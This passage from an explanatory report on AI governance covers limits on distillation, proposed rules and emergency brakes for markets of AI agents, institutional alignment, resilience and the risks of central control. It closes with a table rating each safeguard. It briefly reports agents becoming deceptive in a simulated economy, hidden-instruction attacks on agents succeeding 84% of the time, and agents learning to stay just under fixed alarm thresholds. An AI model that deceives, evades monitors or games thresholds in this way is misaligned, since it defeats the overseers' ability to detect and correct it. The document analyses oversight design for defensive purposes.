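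Limits on distillation depend mostly on the companies that sell access to closed models. They can block suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning steps and cap how much each customer buys. A cap alone achieves little because a buyer can use many accounts. If each account could buy 10 million tokens a day, 14 accounts could collect the 4 billion tokens needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 in about a month, and 334 could collect the 100 billion that MiniMax may have collected from Claude in the same time. Sellers would also have to check who their customers are and warn each other about suspects, or a buyer could spread its purchases among several sellers.

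If these measures worked, chip controls would become more effective. Suppose distillation cuts the computing a developer needs to a quarter, and export controls cut its supply to a quarter. A developer that lost both distillation and the chips would have to make up a factor of 16. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about two and a half years, compared with 15 months for the loss of chips alone.

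The case for openness is also strong. Outside researchers can examine a published model directly, including for flaws that other models may inherit from it. Openness also keeps users from depending on one seller and spreads capabilities, which Chan and colleagues think could help preserve checks on power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they look for protection beyond aligning models and restricting access to them. If they are right, limits on weights can provide months of protection but not permanent safety. A few months could matter a lot when a new model makes it easier to cause harm that takes a long time to prepare for. For most other abilities, the benefits of openness seem likely to outweigh those of delay.

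### Rules for a market of agents

Restrictions on chips and weights take effect before agents start working together. Tomašev and colleagues, who expect general ability to appear first in networks of agents, also propose rules for how agents deal with each other. Their plan has four layers: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and external regulation.

The market would keep agents away from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure. They could get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check their payments, code and messages before these affected the outside world. Complete isolation would be safer but would make the agents nearly useless, because every channel they need for valuable work is also one they could use to do damage. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. Human checks are also hard to sustain at scale. If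 10,000 agents each ask for one approval an hour and each approval takes two minutes, the market needs more than 330 reviewers on duty at all times.

Each agent, including any created by other agents, would have an unforgeable digital identity linked to a verified legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record agents' decisions and transactions, so investigators could trace a harmful result back through several companies.

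Under a reputation system, agents with good records would gain access to more demanding work, while those that broke the rules would lose access. Reputation alone may not be enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a simulated economy in which 31% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents accumulated wealth more than three times as fast as honest ones.

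Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a bond before high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If an owner saves $1,000 by skipping a safety check and the overseer catches one violation in ten, the bond must be more than $10,000 to deter cheating. Some failures could cost billions, and only the largest companies could afford a bond that size.

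The market could also charge agents for harming other participants. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, because the copies would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Small taxes on messages between agents could discourage spam and rapid probing for weaknesses.

**Emergency brakes.** Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices crash. In an agent market, similar brakes would respond to a sudden rise in transactions, a group taking over most of the resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The market might first raise fees for the fastest agents, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity.

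Some of the brakes specifically target recursive improvement. If a group of agents began to create new agents unusually fast, or its test scores jumped, the market would quarantine the group and restrict its resources. In an emergency, operators could disable the tools that let agents modify themselves. These brakes could work where developer rules can't. No firm in the earlier ring of five could see the whole loop, but a market operator with records of all five trades could notice it and interrupt one of them. But this depends on the gains moving through the market, and many would instead travel in published papers, in new chips or with staff who change jobs.

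**Standards for each agent.** An agent would have to pass safety tests before entering the market, and again as the tests improved. Overseers would need a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it had passed on to other agents. The agent would also have to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or messages, which is difficult. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84% of the time on average.

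**Monitoring.** Independent overseers would watch the whole market, using AI tools to keep up with the traffic. Fixed alarm levels would be easy to evade. If a circuit breaker trips at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents can learn to stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some thresholds kept secret and changed over time. They also want testers to attack both individual agents and groups of them.

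**Outside regulation.** Courts would need a way to decide who pays when many agents contribute to one harm. Corporate law offers a model, since it can hold a company liable without dividing the blame among its employees. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. If insurance were compulsory, agents that were refused cover would be kept out of the market. Governments would limit how much computing power any group of agents could accumulate, and coordinate their rules so unsafe agents couldn't move to a more lenient country.

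Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of safeguards because they don't expect any one measure to be enough. The layers would protect well only if they failed for different reasons, but many of them depend on the identity register. An owner who could register under false names could abandon a bad reputation and start again, while courts and insurers wouldn't know whom to charge. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the measures are still undeveloped.

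### Who would run the market and why firms would join

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that licensed private auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents. Someone would still have to run the identity register and the emergency brakes. A large cloud company has the technical means to do this, but it might compete with the firms it supervised. A government could be more neutral but has authority only within its borders. An industry body could work across borders, but its members would pay for it and might prefer lenient rules.

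Ruan proposes to divide the power instead. One set of institutions would write the rules for a task, another would carry it out on secure hardware, and a third would check the result before anyone could use it. A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls, would enforce the separation. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which is developing this system and has a digital token for it, so he has an interest in its adoption. The paper's example, cross-border payments, is only a design, so it doesn't show that the system would work in practice.

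Firms would join the market if it brought them enough business. Suppose an agent earns its owner $100 per job, and the market's checks reduce this to $80. The owner gains from joining only if the market brings more than 25% more jobs. Governments could make joining more worthwhile by buying only from certified agents, and banks or insurers could require certification too. Without such pressure, careful firms would pay for the checks while others traded more cheaply elsewhere.

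The fastest feedback loops would probably stay outside an agent market, because a developer's research agents work for the developer and don't need to find customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. Market rules can therefore affect improvement that passes between firms, but they do little about a company privately improving its own models.

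### Institutional alignment

Evans and colleagues make a more general case for governing agents through institutions. Developers now align models largely by correcting their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't extend to billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment*, in which agents would have defined roles and the rules of each role would matter more than which agent filled it. In a courtroom, for example, the judge and jury have the same duties whoever they are.

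The experiment with nine-agent teams gives this idea some support, since appointing a safety lead helped make teams much safer without any change of model. But which model fills a role still matters, because copies of one model may share blind spots. Rules for an auditing role should therefore cover which base models are eligible.

Evans and colleagues also want government and private AI systems to check each other. A labour department's AI might test a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments used by another branch of government. Their principle is that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". But a government would probably have to buy its auditing systems from the companies it was auditing, and those companies might keep their best models for themselves.

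### Resilience

Society can also prepare for failures that nobody prevents. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and want to make it central. It is especially useful here because it works regardless of who caused the problem. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a closed American model, an open Chinese one or a group of agents with several owners.

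Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. If so, institutions will have some time to adapt. As evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research, they cite a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading agents produced. Chan and colleagues, however, describe an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. We can't infer much from either result about how long institutions will have, because agents can speed up AI research without writing good papers on their own.

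The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience, Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect against the risks, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) in *Load-Bearing*. An electricity company that can no longer run its grid without AI has become less resilient, even if the AI makes blackouts rarer in normal times.

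Chan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many defences require physical work, so they may not keep pace with attacks that AI speeds up. In cybersecurity, the two may keep pace because AI can speed up both. AI could also help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient.

Faster design could hurt defenders even if it helps both sides equally. Suppose that designing a new virus or a vaccine against it takes a year, and that testing, producing and distributing the vaccine takes another. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the physical work still takes a year, and ten new viruses could appear in that time instead of one.

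This is a good objection to relying on responses that start only after a threat appears. It is weaker against defences set up beforehand that work against many threats, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment. Kapoor and colleagues also don't treat physical delays as fixed, asking, for example, whether computer simulation and regulatory reform could speed up drug testing. Some delays would remain, so limiting access to the most dangerous biological abilities is still valuable while defenders catch up.

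Chan and colleagues accept that society needs to adapt. They propose emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI, as well as funding for better medical defences. They also want citizens to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. This would address the weakness of resilience measures against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any attack. Such tools can help only if courts and elections still have the power to act on what citizens find.

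### Central control and concentrated power

Controls on chips, model weights and agent markets need someone with the authority to enforce them, and that authority can be dangerous too. Chan and colleagues warn that as governments automate their work, leaders will need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. A leader who could also decide which companies may run large data centres would be even more powerful. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger in agent markets, where people or agents who gained control of the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

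The danger depends on what the controller can do. A register of chips gives a government information but no way to switch them off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a back door for the government. An authority that could halt work in any data centre would be far more powerful, and foreign customers might respond by buying chips from another country, which would weaken the controls.

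R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also objects that putting the Act in the defence bill prevents proper debate. The objection has force because a law that allows only location checks could later become a basis for stronger powers.

Dividing the authority to stop work among several bodies can reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose at least three of five bodies must approve any shutdown, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse that authority. If these risks are independent, the chance that abusers control at least three bodies is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single body. But if one government appoints all five, it could take control of them together. Several bodies also take longer to act than one, which matters more as AI progress speeds up.

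How much central control is justified depends partly on how far ahead the leading company is. If one company is outgrowing everyone else, power is already concentrating, and a public authority that can limit the company's computing may be the only check on it. If advances spread quickly among many firms, rivals still provide some checks, and a strong central authority might itself concentrate power. But controls on individual developers work worst when improvement is distributed, so the case for acting on shared inputs is also strongest then. Registers and location checks are a reasonable place to start because they show governments where computing power is without giving them direct control over it.

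### Where each safeguard works

In the table, a safeguard *acts* if it can substantially restrain the loop, *leaks* if important parts escape it, and *fails* if it has little effect. Resilience doesn't restrain improvement, so the ratings in its row refer to the resulting harm.

| Safeguard | One system | One company | AI industry and chip makers | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | **Acts:** the developer can inspect the system and stop it | **Acts:** staff and auditors can examine most of the loop | **Leaks:** each company's rules end where another company's work begins | **Fails:** most firms in the loop don't develop AI |
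| Controls on computing | **Leaks:** an agent can revise its own code with few chips | **Leaks:** the company can improve software on chips it already has | **Acts:** each round through hardware needs chips from a few makers | **Leaks:** a worldwide cap blocks spending on chips, but export controls redirect it |
| Limits on open weights and distillation | **Leaks:** nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded | **Fails:** the company can build on its own models | **Leaks:** papers, staff and foreign models still spread advances | **Fails:** firms can buy access to closed models |
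| Rules for agent markets | **Fails:** an agent that improves alone needs no trading partners | **Fails:** the company's agents can work together outside the market | **Leaks:** ideas and chips also move outside the market | **Leaks:** brakes can slow trade between agents, but firms may trade elsewhere |
| Resilience | **Acts:** backups and other defences limit what one faulty system can damage | **Leaks:** defences may be too weak against a company far ahead of everyone else | **Leaks:** physical defences may improve more slowly than AI | **Leaks:** institutions can adapt, but people may lose the power to make them do so |
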